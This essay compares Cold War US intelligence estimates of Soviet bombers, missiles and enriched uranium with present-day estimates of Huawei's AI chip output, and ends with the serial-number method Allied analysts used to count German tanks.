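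Counting chips can also make Huawei look weaker than it is. IDC's data show Nvidia shipping 2.2 million AI chips in China in 2025, 2.7 times as many as Huawei. Reuters did not report which models these were, but Nvidia designed its H20 for the Chinese market. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, has more than six times the H20's processing power. If all 2.2 million chips were H20s, they would equal fewer than 370,000 H100s, well below Huawei's 590,000.

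The conversion to H100s also has weaknesses. For work that could use 8-bit numbers, a 910C runs only at its 16-bit speed and counts as just 0.4 of an H100, which lowers Huawei's total for 2026 from 880,000 to about 710,000. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed 60 per cent as well as an H100, rather than the 81 per cent the conversion assumes. Epoch AI writes that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascends, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

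Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on calculations per second. Counting only the chips that Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times Huawei's in calculations per second but 71 times Huawei's in memory bandwidth.

Huawei remains far behind Nvidia on either measure, and would even if it made many more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 2 million Huawei chips in 2026 would provide only about 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power.

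## When does reasoning from capacity make a rival look stronger than it is?

Analysts who reason from capacity overestimate a rival when they do not know how it uses its factories and assume the use they fear most. The largest mistake about the Soviet Union was misjudging what its leaders wanted, which accounts for about half of the error in the bomber forecast for mid-1957. The largest overestimates of Chinese AI chip output come from counting processor dies without counting the memory that goes beside them.

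### Reading a ceiling as a forecast

If a reader takes an estimate of what factories could make as a forecast of what they will make, the number will be too high whenever the rival has other uses for its factories or money. This happened with the figure of 500 Soviet missiles, which the agencies had called an arbitrary measure. In the summer of 1958 Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, gave that figure to Senator Stuart Symington, who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force. Symington then told the President, in *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, that "the CIA estimates the Soviets will have 500 ICBM's by 1960 or 1961".

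Even specialists sometimes treat an estimate of what a rival could build as a prediction of what it will build. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes the December 1957 estimate as a prediction of up to 500 deployed missiles by mid-1961 and compares it with the four that existed.

The estimators themselves had started from the most a country could produce. Smith's *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, written in 1969 from inside the estimates office, traces the missile error mainly to American missile experts, who had given their opinion of how many missiles a country could manufacture in a given time after a successful test. Smith explains that "probably" in an estimate meant a chance of about 60 or 65 per cent, so the forecast that Moscow would "probably" have 800 heavy bombers left more than one chance in three that it would not. Smith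 adds that senior readers paid little attention to such qualifications.

US officials were also estimating the most Huawei could make when they concluded in 2025 that it could produce a few million 910Cs the next year. Epoch AI's estimate for all of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 is only 1.5 million. But an estimate of maximum output can be too low. The Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips in 2025, about a quarter of what it shipped.

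### Giving the plant to the most feared product

A forecast that depends on factories switching products will usually be too high unless someone has seen them switching. Heavy bombers were a small part of Soviet aircraft production. Dulles told Symington's Senate subcommittee in a CIA briefing, *Communist Bloc Air Capabilities Through Mid-1959* (1956), that the Soviet Union had bought over 5,400 combat aircraft in 1955, with a total airframe weight of 70 million pounds. The CIA later counted only 38 heavy bombers among them. If each weighed as much as a Bison, heavy bombers made up about 6 per cent of the total weight.

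The agencies looked for factories that were switching to heavy bombers. In November 1957 they considered whether an unknown second plant had begun to make Bisons, but the CIA recorded that the agencies had "almost no evidence" of one. They had evidence that other plants capable of building heavy bombers were still making Badgers or preparing to make transports or tankers. They nevertheless forecast 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers for 1960.

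Chip analysts have mostly avoided this mistake because they know SMIC's advanced lines also make phone processors. If 45,000 wafers a month all went to Huawei's 950, they would yield over 17 million chips a year at the lower defect density used earlier, and nobody forecasts anything close to that. A milder version of the mistake is harder to notice. At the same defect density, making the dies for the 5 million 910Cs in SemiAnalysis's 2026 calculation would take about 39,000 wafers a month, nearly two-thirds of the capacity SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have. After Huawei's phone processors, fewer than 10,000 wafers a month would remain for all of SMIC's other customers.

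### Treating the first units as a sample

The first few units show that a programme exists but reveal little about how fast it will grow. In two Soviet cases, analysts' forecasts were more accurate before a spectacular event than after it. The 1954 forecast of about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959 was nearly right, but the agencies abandoned it after the Moscow air displays of 1955. According to Garthoff, between 1954 and March 1957 the agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. After the first long-range test and Sputnik, they brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959.

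A single sighting can still be useful. In 1951 observers identified one aircraft as a Soviet heavy bomber, and nobody ever saw that type again. Smith writes that from then on the estimators expected heavy bombers to join the Soviet forces, as they did in 1954. The estimators had enough evidence to predict that heavy bombers would enter service, but not how many.

Huawei's early chips are also a poor sample because an analyst who took the 800,000 chips of 2025 as China's rate of production would be counting stockpiled foreign dies and memory.

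### Assuming that the rival learns as fast as one's own industry

American analysts often had only their own industry to go by. In the CIA's *NIE 11-12-55* (1955), the agencies wrote that they based their estimates of several kinds of Soviet missile largely on supposed Soviet requirements and American experience. According to the CIA, they said the same about missiles in general two years later, in their study of Soviet deception.

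The Soviet case does not show whether this assumption was wrong, because the Soviets never tried to build their first ICBM in large numbers. The evidence from the bombers is no clearer. The agencies thought Bison production might be slow because the Soviets were waiting for more powerful engines, but considered it more likely that they had deliberately kept the programme modest.

The evidence from China is stronger. If an analyst assumed that CXMT's yield for its newest high-bandwidth memory matched SK Hynix's, they would expect roughly three times as many working stacks as Reuters' figures imply. SMIC also needs eight months to turn a wafer into finished chips, which slows its learning.

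### Leaving out a scarce input

An estimate that counts only the plentiful inputs will be too high. The American agencies knew this, and in the CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate Number 11-5-57* (1957) they judged that a shortage of electronic equipment would seriously restrict Soviet missile production until about 1958. They expected the shortage to ease just as large-scale ICBM production might begin, so it did little to lower their forecasts for 1960 and 1961. In those years the Soviet Union instead lacked finished launch sites, largely by choice.

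For Huawei, the missing input is memory. Its dies might be enough for 5 million 910Cs, more than three times the total number of AI chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei can finish in 2026.

### Where the forecast for mid-1957 went wrong

In August 1956 the agencies forecast that Soviet units would have about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957. They had spent almost three months agreeing on the estimate. According to the CIA's *Post-Mortem on NIE 11-4-56* (1956), the number of heavy bombers already in service was among the hardest points to settle.

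In May 1957, the Board of National Estimates thought there were 65 to 85 Soviet bombers in units. By November, the agencies' best evidence, reported in the CIA's annual estimate, pointed to about 50 Bisons and 40 Bears on 1 July. The forecast for that date was therefore about 130 aircraft too high.

The surviving figures allow a rough division of this error:

- **Starting count.** The agencies believed that factories had built about 40 aircraft of each type by 1 July 1956. The CIA's later tables suggest about 35.
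- **Production rate.** In January 1957 the Army's intelligence chief calculated what present production would provide by 1960. His figures, in the CIA's special estimate, imply about 3.1 Bisons and 4.6 Bears a month, or 37 and 55 in a year. Actual production over the 12 months was about 30 and 15.
- **Soviet aims.** To reach the forecast, factories had to deliver at least 50 Bisons and 90 Bears in the year, well above the rates that the Army's figures imply. Instead, Bear production stopped after 1956. If it had continued at that year's actual rate of three a month, there would have been about 21 more Bears.

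| Source of the error | Bisons | Bears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting count too high | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Current production rate too high | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Expected increase in production did not come | 13 | 35 | 48 |
| Bear production stopped | – | 21 | 21 |
| Aircraft built but not yet in units | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| **Total** | **40** | **90** | **130** |

The two rows that depend most on Soviet decisions, the missing increase and the end of Bear production, add up to 69 aircraft, or just over half of the error. The wrong production rate accounts for a fifth, and the starting count for less than a tenth. With the May count instead, the total error is 135 to 155 aircraft, but the starting count still accounts for only 10 of them.

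This division is approximate. The expected increase may include an allowance for learning as well as a guess about Soviet aims. The last row assumes that the forecasters expected every new aircraft to go straight to a unit. If they allowed for some still being in testing or delivery, they must have expected even more production, and part of that row should be counted in the missing increase.

The Bears account for more than two-thirds of the error, although the public argument was mostly about the Bison. The starting count had been much worse a few months earlier. In March 1956 the agencies estimated that 75 heavy bombers were in units at the start of the year, but by the CIA's later count only 40 had left the factories by then. In April Dulles told Symington's subcommittee that there were about 90. By August the agencies had largely corrected the starting count, but their forecast for the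 following summer was still more than twice the true number.

### Deception and self-deception

A scientific panel under James Killian had urged the agencies to look for hoaxes, so they studied whether Moscow was fooling them. They finished the study on 28 May 1957 and still used the forecast of 800 bombers, although the Board of National Estimates had questioned it less than two weeks earlier.

The analysts thought it unlikely that Moscow had tricked them into overcounting its existing bombers, because their latest evidence had lowered the count and, as the CIA study points out, Soviet officials could easily have withheld or altered much of that evidence. They also doubted that Moscow was hiding a larger force, since several independent sources gave no sign of one.

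The analysts were less sure about the future. They wrote that the easiest important hoax would be to make them overestimate the coming build-up, and that it would also be the hardest to discover. Moscow would only have to keep its bomber programme going at a leisurely pace. They judged this unlikely, but their only reason was the same argument about Soviet needs that had produced the forecast, so their judgment was not an independent check on it.

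The study also explains well how analysts deceive themselves. They accept new information if it fits the picture they already have, and the more detailed that picture becomes, the harder it is to change. For example, the agencies suggested that they would be slow to recognise signs of Soviet weakness. They had recently done something similar with the bombers, accepting evidence of a smaller force and then raising the forecast.

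Deception explains little of the error by 1957, because the agencies no longer relied on the 1955 air display. Smith likewise denies that Khrushchev's boasts caused the missile overestimate. In Congress, however, Symington's subcommittee still cited the 1955 display in early 1957 as proof that the Soviet Union could produce modern long-range bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings* (1957).

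Production targets can also mislead when no one intends to deceive. In the April 1956 briefing, Dulles cited the Soviet five-year plan, which called for electronics output to triple by 1960, as evidence that Soviet industry could support complex weapons. By November 1957 Moscow had abandoned the plan, partly because consumers, industry and defence were competing for the same resources.

Huawei's roadmaps and targets are better evidence than an air display, because customers will notice if the chips do not arrive. But Huawei also has a reason to promise a lot, since buyers who expect plenty of Ascends have less reason to commit to Nvidia. If Huawei makes only two-thirds of the 950PRs it plans for 2026, Epoch AI's total for the year falls from 1.5 million chips to 1.25 million.

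### Who gains from a strong rival?

The US Air Force stood to gain from high estimates of the Soviet bomber force. Its Chief of Staff told Symington's subcommittee in 1956 that he had asked for six more wings of long-range jet bombers, about 300 B-52s, and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had held up the request for months. The subcommittee concluded that the United States had too few such bombers and no programme to build enough, and that the Soviet Union had more jet heavy bombers and was building them faster. It also complained of "a tendency to either ignore or underestimate Soviet military progress". It published these conclusions in early 1957. That year, the American armed forces accepted about five times as many heavy bombers as Soviet factories built.

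The senators had grounds for concern, because Dulles had told them to expect about 700 Soviet heavy bombers by mid-1959. But he was partly passing on the Air Force's view. Each service took the lead on its Soviet counterpart, and Garthoff explains that the CIA at first accepted the Air Force's projections. The Air Force wanted more bombers, and it was also the main source of the estimates that justified them.

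Symington's 1958 letter shows how a strong prior belief can affect the use of evidence. Dulles had told him of only six Soviet ICBM tests. Symington noted that the United States planned about 100 Atlas tests by the time it had some 64 missiles ready, so six tests did not fit with 500 Soviet missiles in two or three years. He concluded that the CIA had missed most of the tests, rather than that 500 was too many, and cited two sources, one putting the number of tests at about 55 and the other at about 80. A joint working group later counted eight up to the end of 1958.

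Interests do not explain everything, however. The Army and the Navy were competing with the Air Force for money, so they too had something to gain from their view of Soviet bombers, yet their lower estimates proved more accurate. The three services together wanted about $48 billion for 1958, while the administration was trying to hold defence spending to about $35 billion. The agencies also underestimated the Soviet medium bomber force between 1954 and 1957, which is hard to blame on the Air Force's wish for a larger threat.

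A strong Huawei makes an export ban look pointless, which helps both Nvidia and officials who want to allow sales, and Nvidia's figure for 2025 was too high. The Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, had reason to show that they were working, and its ceiling was too low. Each error suited the organisation that made it, but Nvidia was much closer, even though it had the most obvious commercial interest.

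### Is it safer to err high?

Many intelligence officers thought overestimating was the prudent choice. As Garthoff describes their reasoning, an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. This argument is sometimes correct.

Suppose a rival may have 100, 200, 400 or 800 bombers, with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. Preparing for too many causes a loss of 1 unit per extra bomber, and preparing for too few causes a loss of 4 units per missing bomber.

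| Prepare for | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 100 bombers | 640 |
| 200 bombers | 440 |
| 400 bombers | 340 |
| 800 bombers | 540 |

A planner who prepares for the worst case prepares for 400, although the rival will probably have 200 or fewer. This is worse on average than preparing for 200, unless a shortfall does more than nine times as much harm as an excess.

The example also shows why analysts should leave the safety margin to the planner. If they report only the figure of 400, a planner may take it as the most likely number, add a further margin and prepare for 800. Analysts should instead give the planner the range and the probabilities, so that the planner can decide how large a margin to add. Garthoff similarly argues that policymakers should have chosen whether to prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, but that intelligence officers sometimes made the choice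 for them.

He also objects that the officers treated the Soviet threat as fixed, when Soviet leaders might respond to what the United States built. In the example, preparing for 400 bombers might provoke the rival, raising the chance of 800 from 10 to 20 per cent and lowering the chance of 400 to 10 per cent. The average cost of preparing for 400 would then be 500, which is more than the cost of preparing for 200.

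For chips, it is unclear whether overestimating or underestimating a rival is the more cautious error. A government that overestimates Huawei's output may license exports it would otherwise refuse, giving China computing power that Huawei could not have supplied. It may also tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Planners who want to err on the safe side therefore have to decide first which policy the estimate will be used to justify.

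## When does it make a rival look weaker than it is?

Reasoning from capacity makes a rival look weaker than it is when analysts miss a plant, a process or a stock of parts and so set the ceiling too low. This happened when Soviet engineers put centrifuges into old uranium plants, and again when SMIC made advanced chips without the most advanced machines. The low forecasts of Soviet missiles in the 1960s had a different cause. Soviet factories could easily have built more, but American analysts thought Soviet leaders did not want more.

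### Missile forecasts after the missile gap

Within about two years of the end of the missile gap, US forecasts of Soviet ICBMs had become too low. The table compares some of the forecasts Garthoff collected with the number of launchers the Soviet Union later had.

| Date of forecast | Year forecast | Launchers forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
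| October 1965 | 1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

Every count was above the top of the range. Even the Air Force's 1964 forecast was too low. It expected only 600 to 900 launchers by mid-1970, though in June 1961 the Air Force had expected 1,450 by mid-1966.

The count of 858 is probably too low for 1969. Garthoff also gives nearly 700 launchers for mid-1967, "rising rapidly", and 1,371 for 1970. If there were only 858 in 1969, growth would have been slow for two years, and then more than 500 launchers would have been added in one. If the true number for 1969 was higher, the 1963 forecast was further off than it looks.

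But the later counts include missiles meant for targets in Europe and Asia. The Soviet Union eventually had about 310 of these, and the United States insisted on counting them as ICBMs because they had the range to reach America. Without them, the figure of 1,601 falls to about 1,290, only slightly above the top of the 1966 forecast. The forecasts for 1970 would still be far too low, since only 80 of that year's launchers were meant for targets in Europe and Asia.

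In two 1974 articles in the journal *Foreign Policy*, the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared American forecasts of Soviet forces with later counts and argued that the forecasts had usually been too low. He was attacking the belief that American officials constantly exaggerated the Soviet threat and so drove an arms race.

Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, disagreed with Wohlstetter, and people still dispute what Wohlstetter meant. According to a letter in the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), Warnke misstated Wohlstetter's views, because Wohlstetter had not written that the United States was spending too little. A study presented by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) builds on Wohlstetter's work to dispute the "action-reaction" account of arms races, in which American weapons programmes provoke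 rivals into building more.

Low forecasts are weak evidence against that account. If Soviet leaders built more than 1,000 ICBMs partly because the United States had done so, analysts who ignored this reaction would have forecast too few. Whether the forecasts were too low also depends on the years chosen, because those made from 1957 to 1961 were far too high. Launchers are only one measure of strength. By Garthoff's figures, the Soviet Union passed the United States in ICBM launchers in 1969, but in 1980 the United States still had 9,200 long-range warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000.

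### Why the missile forecasts were low

Embarrassment over the missile gap may have made the agencies cautious, and the Air Force's change of mind fits this explanation. But the agencies were not cautious about the near future. In an estimate published by the U.S. State Department, they expected 250 to 350 launchers by mid-1965, including 20 to 25 at the test range. Garthoff puts the actual number at 209.

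Reliance on satellite photographs explains more of the underestimate. Analysts could see most of the launchers that would be ready within about two years by watching construction. The number of launchers hardly changed between 1963 and 1965, because the Soviet Union was between two generations of missile. An analyst who looked at the sites in October 1964 would probably have seen few signs of the coming build-up.

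To forecast the Soviet force of 1970, the analysts also had to assume where the build-up would stop. In 1964 they wrote, without dissent, that they did not believe Moscow aimed to match the United States in total long-range missiles and bombers, and they repeated this for four years. In 1965 they based the forecast on the assumption that Soviet leaders wanted "a satisfactory deterrent". Garthoff agrees that a few hundred protected missiles would have been enough to deter. But the United States, which also wanted mainly to deter, had already chosen to build more than 1,000.

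The analysts' wrong view of Soviet aims was therefore probably the main cause, though they seem to have revised it to fit the launchers they were seeing. When they raised the forecast in 1966, they added that Moscow might also want to limit damage in a war and support its foreign policy. They accepted rough parity as the minimum Soviet goal only in 1969, when the Soviet Union was already overtaking the United States in ICBM launchers.

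### The other side of a wrong allocation

If analysts assign a factory's work to the wrong product, they overestimate one weapon and underestimate another. In March 1956 the agencies forecast 1,400 long-range bombers for mid-1959, half of them heavy. By 1960, according to Garthoff, the Soviet Union had more than 1,400 jet medium bombers, and it never had more than about 200 heavy bombers and tankers. The forecast total was only a little too low, but it included far too many heavy bombers and far too few medium ones.

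The agencies made a similar mistake with missiles that could reach Europe and Asia but not the United States. In 1960 they thought Moscow needed 250 launchers. They raised the expected total to 275–300 in June 1961, 350–450 that September and 550–650 in July 1962. By March 1963 about 600 launchers were complete and 75 more were under construction. The agencies then forecast a total of 700 to 750, and the Soviet Union stopped at 709.

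At first, these forecasts were too low while the ICBM forecasts were too high, so a general habit of exaggeration or caution cannot explain both. Garthoff blames the American view of Europe and Asia as "peripheral". Soviet leaders, by contrast, had American and allied nuclear forces close to their borders. As late as 1963, the estimators admitted they had difficulty understanding why Moscow gave these weapons such priority.

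### New centrifuges in old uranium plants

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, in which engineers have raised the share of the isotope uranium-235 from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. The first large Soviet enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which means pumping a uranium gas through many fine barriers. The pumps use so much electricity that analysts could estimate output from a plant's power supply:

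**Enriched uranium a year = electricity used × enrichment work per unit of electricity ÷ enrichment work per kilogram**

Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). A kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium took about 211 SWU, according to figures in Podvig's *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (2011).

American experts underestimated Soviet enrichment from the start. According to War on the Rocks, one of the industrialists advising General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American atomic bomb project, thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a diffusion plant. The first Soviet plant began operating in November 1949, about four years after the war, although it initially produced less than a fifth of a kilogram a day of material that needed further enrichment.

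Bukharin writes in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that by 1965 the agencies had identified every Soviet centre that made plutonium or enriched uranium. They had also used overhead photographs and analysis of the electricity grid to estimate the diffusion plants' power supply reasonably accurately. But they were very uncertain about the plants' efficiency, because they could not see inside.

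Uncertainty about efficiency can make an estimate too high or too low, and US estimates from around 1961 seem to have been too high. According to NonproArchive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), US analysts thought the Soviet Union had made the equivalent of 76 tons of weapon-grade uranium-235 by mid-1961 and would have made 285 tons by mid-1966. Making the extra 209 tons over those five years would have taken about 8.8 million SWU a year, but by Podvig's figures, the Soviet plants had a capacity of only about 5 million in 1963.

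The error reversed when the Soviets turned to centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning the gas very fast and need much less electricity than diffusion. Soviet engineers opened a pilot plant in 1957 inside a former diffusion building at Novouralsk in the Urals. In July 1964 the US agencies judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely because the diffusion complex was so large.

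How wrong the agencies were in 1964 depends on when the first industrial centrifuge plant opened. Bukharin thinks it was complete by that year, while Podvig thinks it opened in stages between 1964 and 1966. If Podvig is right, the agencies were nearly correct about current production but missed the growth that was about to come. A US document from September 1969 still described Soviet centrifuge work as experimental and speculative, according to NonproArchive's *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023). By 1971 the centrifuges at Novouralsk had almost four times the enrichment capacity of the diffusion plant that remained there.

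The Soviet Union worked hard to keep its centrifuge project secret. When Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on it, went home and patented a centrifuge in the West, Soviet officials decided not to object, to avoid revealing their interest.

Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, calculates that the complete switch from diffusion to centrifuges cut the electricity used for enrichment by about nine-tenths while capacity doubled or tripled, so each unit of electricity produced 20 to 30 times as much enrichment. An analyst who kept estimating output from electricity use at the old efficiency would have concluded that output was collapsing. Photographs of the buildings would not have corrected the error, because many of the centrifuges went into the old diffusion halls.

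In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, revealed that the country's stock of highly enriched uranium was more than twice as large as commonly believed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*. The newspaper put the stock at more than 1,200 tons. The United States had agreed to buy 500 tons, apparently thinking that this was most of Russia's stock.

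Mikhailov had a reason to advertise a large stock because he had uranium to sell, but Podvig reached a similar figure from the histories of individual plants. He estimates that the Soviet Union produced about 1,250 tons, give or take 120, not counting the uranium for naval fuel and some reactors. Centrifuges did about 70 per cent of all Soviet enrichment work up to 1988.

However, the missed centrifuges cannot fully explain the surprise of 1993. By Podvig's figures, the diffusion plants produced about 120 million SWU in total, while reactor fuel, naval fuel and exports used about 136 million. Anyone who estimated the diffusion plants' output correctly but left out the centrifuges would have found nothing left for weapons. The people who believed in a stock of up to 600 tons must have overestimated the diffusion plants' output or allowed for some centrifuges. The secret American estimates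 may also have been better than the common belief.

### The Bears that the factory count missed

On 6 July 1962 the US agencies approved an estimate of 55 Bear bombers in Soviet units. By 8 August they had raised it by 27 to 45 per cent, to between 70 and 80, after what the CIA described as a new assessment of heavy bombers in the Soviet long-range air force.

The new figure was well above the 52 Bears that the CIA had thought the Soviets built between 1955 and 1960. The agencies had probably missed aircraft from the known factory. It also overhauled old Bears, and observers may have mistaken some new aircraft for repaired ones. The agencies still believed that production had ended, so they were not suggesting that a secret factory existed. But if the missing Bears came off the line after 1956, production did not stop as abruptly as it does in the CIA's tables.

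The correction raised the total number of heavy bombers and tankers only slightly, from 165 to between 170 and 200. Retirements were harder to forecast. The agencies expected the number of Bisons to fall to between 70 and 90 by mid-1967, but in 1969 the CIA still expected 75 to 85 to be in service in mid-1970. An analyst who knows exactly what a factory made can still underestimate the force if the rival keeps its old weapons longer than expected.

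### Advanced chips without the most advanced machines

In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm-class processor made by SMIC. The next month Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, told Congress she had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale.

This was a reasonable description of what one phone could prove. The processor showed that SMIC's process worked, but not how many wafers SMIC could make or how many of the chips on them failed. But a listener could easily mistake the lack of evidence of large-scale production for evidence that SMIC could not manage it.

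By early 2026 SMIC was producing at scale, even by Nikkei's low estimate. This does not show how much it was making in September 2023. Raimondo may have been right about that month and still have given Congress a poor guide to the next two years.

SMIC also improved the process. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) reports on a teardown of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max, whose Kirin 9030 processor was made on SMIC's N+3 process. Metal pitch is the distance from one wire on a chip to the next. In at least one part of the Kirin, it is smaller than in an Intel processor made on 18A, one of Intel's newest processes. SMIC achieved this without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines.

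Wire spacing is only one feature of a process, so it does not show that SMIC has caught up with Intel. The teardown also revealed clear limits in Chinese chips, and TechInsights judged N+3 unsuitable for large data-centre chips. Analysts who assumed that SMIC could not make such fine features without EUV were wrong, but those who expected it to have trouble making large chips in large numbers have so far been mostly right.

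Soviet engineers used centrifuges to get far more enrichment from each unit of electricity, whereas SMIC gets fewer wafers from each scanner when it prints finer patterns. So without EUV, SMIC can surprise analysts more easily with the quality of its best chips than with their number.

### Stocks, substitutes and unseen plants

An estimate based on the scarcest input can be too low for two reasons. Analysts may count only current domestic production of that input and leave out stockpiles and smuggled parts. They may also assume that every unit needs the same amount of it, when the rival can redesign the product to use less.

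Huawei had stocks of foreign dies and memory, and its 950PR chip apparently needs no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei had only enough HBM for 250,000 of its 910C chips, it could still make 1 million chips in total by producing 750,000 of the 950PR. An estimate based on HBM would be correct for the 910C but would miss three quarters of Huawei's output.

An analyst who ignores a rival's stock of foreign parts will underestimate this year's output. But the stock eventually runs out, so treating it as regular supply will overestimate output in later years.

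Missed plants are a bigger risk for estimates of Chinese chips than they were for estimates of Soviet uranium. In 1961 US agencies knew of two Soviet diffusion plants and suspected a third, and three were operating. An analyst who counts only SMIC's output leaves out Huawei's own fabs. This made little difference in 2025, but could cause a large underestimate once those fabs are running fully.

### Officials who want the controls to look effective

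The Commerce Department's estimate of at most 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025, far below what Huawei shipped, made the department's export controls look effective. Six months later, when the government was defending its decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, officials thought Huawei could make a few million chips in 2026. That is at least ten times the department's upper estimate for 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's production will less than double. In both cases the error supported government policy at the time, but the two official figures cover different years and may have counted different things, so the change does not prove that anyone adjusted the numbers to suit the policy.

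The forecasters' interests explain less of the error in estimates of Soviet missiles. In 1964 the Air Force would have gained from a larger Soviet threat, yet its forecast for 1970 was also too low.

An underestimate can also make the next estimate too high. Garthoff writes that Americans became more alarmed when the Soviet missile force kept growing because the forecasts of 1963 to 1968 had been low. In 1976 the CIA's director let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, write a competing estimate from the same secret evidence. The panel forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfires, a new medium bomber, by 1984, but the actual number was 235.

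## How can an estimate from capacity be checked, then and now?

The best check on an estimate from capacity is to count or sample the finished goods. Allied analysts did this in the Second World War, using serial numbers to work out how many tanks Germany was making. The conventional estimates turned out to be more than four times too high. Outsiders can learn more about the inputs to Huawei's Ascend chips than the CIA could about those of Soviet bombers, but the chips are much harder to count than the bombers were.

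### German tanks

In early 1943 analysts at the US embassy in London began to study the markings on captured German equipment, first on tyres and then on tanks, lorries, guns and rockets. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) compared the resulting production estimates with official German figures that became available after the war.

Before this, Allied analysts had mostly estimated German production by extrapolating from prewar output, using British or American experience, or by calculating how much equipment the known German units would need. US agencies later used similar reasoning for Soviet bombers. Reports from spies and prisoners conflicted so widely that the Allied analysts could find one to support any rate of output for any plant, and in the end they chose whatever seemed reasonable.

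| Tanks produced in the month | Conventional estimate | Serial-number estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 |

The serial-number estimate was 39 per cent too high for June 1940 but within 10 per cent for the other two months. The comparison slightly favours the serial-number method, because the conventional figures date from August 1942 and the embassy's analysts worked later, with more evidence. But the conventional estimates had not improved much by then. When the embassy issued its first report on tanks, the accepted estimate of all German tanks built so far was about 40,000, while the serial numbers implied no more than 14,000.

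### From serial numbers to a total

Suppose that a factory numbers its tanks from 1 upwards and an army captures five of them, numbered 210, 480, 655, 790 and 900. The factory has made at least 900 tanks, and probably some more, since the army is unlikely to have captured the newest one. The usual estimate adds the average gap between the numbers to the highest number:

**N ≈ m + m/k − 1**

Here m is the highest number seen and k is the number of tanks in the sample, so the estimate is 900 + 180 − 1, or 1,079. The statistician Leo Goodman published the formula in 1952, according to *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026).

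Five tanks still leave a wide margin of error. If the factory had made 1,640, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that all five numbers were 900 or lower. With 20 tanks and the same highest number, the estimate falls to 944, and the total that would give the same 5 per cent chance falls to about 1,050. The percentage error depends almost entirely on the sample size, not on how many tanks exist. The embassy's first tyre study used only about 0.3 per cent of the tyres Germany had made. A later study put production in early 1943 at 175,500 a month, close to the true average of 186,100 for that year. Other Allied estimates were between 900,000 and 1.2 million.

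A single serial number is almost useless for estimating total output. In 1960 American analysts concluded from the markings on a Soviet space exhibit that its last stage was the fifth of its kind. The formula gives a total of nine, but even if the factory had made 100, there would have been a 5 per cent chance of seeing a number that low. The analysts apparently had no serial numbers for the Bison bomber. In 1961 the CIA noted that the West had not examined any recently built Soviet military aircraft.

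The formula also assumes that the series starts at 1. If the starting number is unknown, analysts can instead use the spread, s, between the lowest and highest numbers. *Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) gives the formula for this case as N ≈ s × (1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1. The five tanks above have a spread of 690, which gives an estimate of 1,034.

A more serious difficulty is that captured goods may not be a random sample. Almost 60 per cent of the tyres in the first study came from aircraft, because so many aircraft had crashed in Britain, but aircraft tyres made up only 15 per cent of production, so the analysts had to study them separately. They also found gaps in the tank serial numbers, because German manufacturers started each new model at the beginning of a fresh block of 100 and often left the previous block unfinished. Gearbox numbers were easier to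 analyse, since each type of tank used only one or two unbroken series.

### Estimates that counted parts

Just before the Normandy landings in June 1944, Allied commanders wanted to know how many Panther tanks Germany was making. The analysts had only two Panthers to examine. They looked at the rubber tyres on the wheels, each marked with the number of its mould. All 48 tyres on the older tank came from one plant with nine moulds, while the newer tank's tyres came from three companies. The highest mould number from one company was 77, in a sample of about 20, so the formula gives 77 + 77/20 − 1, or about 80 moulds.

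British manufacturers advised the analysts on how many tyres such moulds could produce. As a check, the analysts worked out the ratio of moulds to tanks for three other German tank types, using their own serial-number estimates of how many were being made. Both methods gave an estimate of about 270 Panthers a month, assuming tank assembly kept up with the wheel factories. German records later showed that the actual figure was 276.

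This was an estimate from capacity, and it worked unusually well. Each mould made tyres of one size, so the analysts knew what it was for, and they could test the ratio of moulds to tanks on other German models. The wheel factories must also have been working close to capacity, and tank assembly must have kept pace with them.

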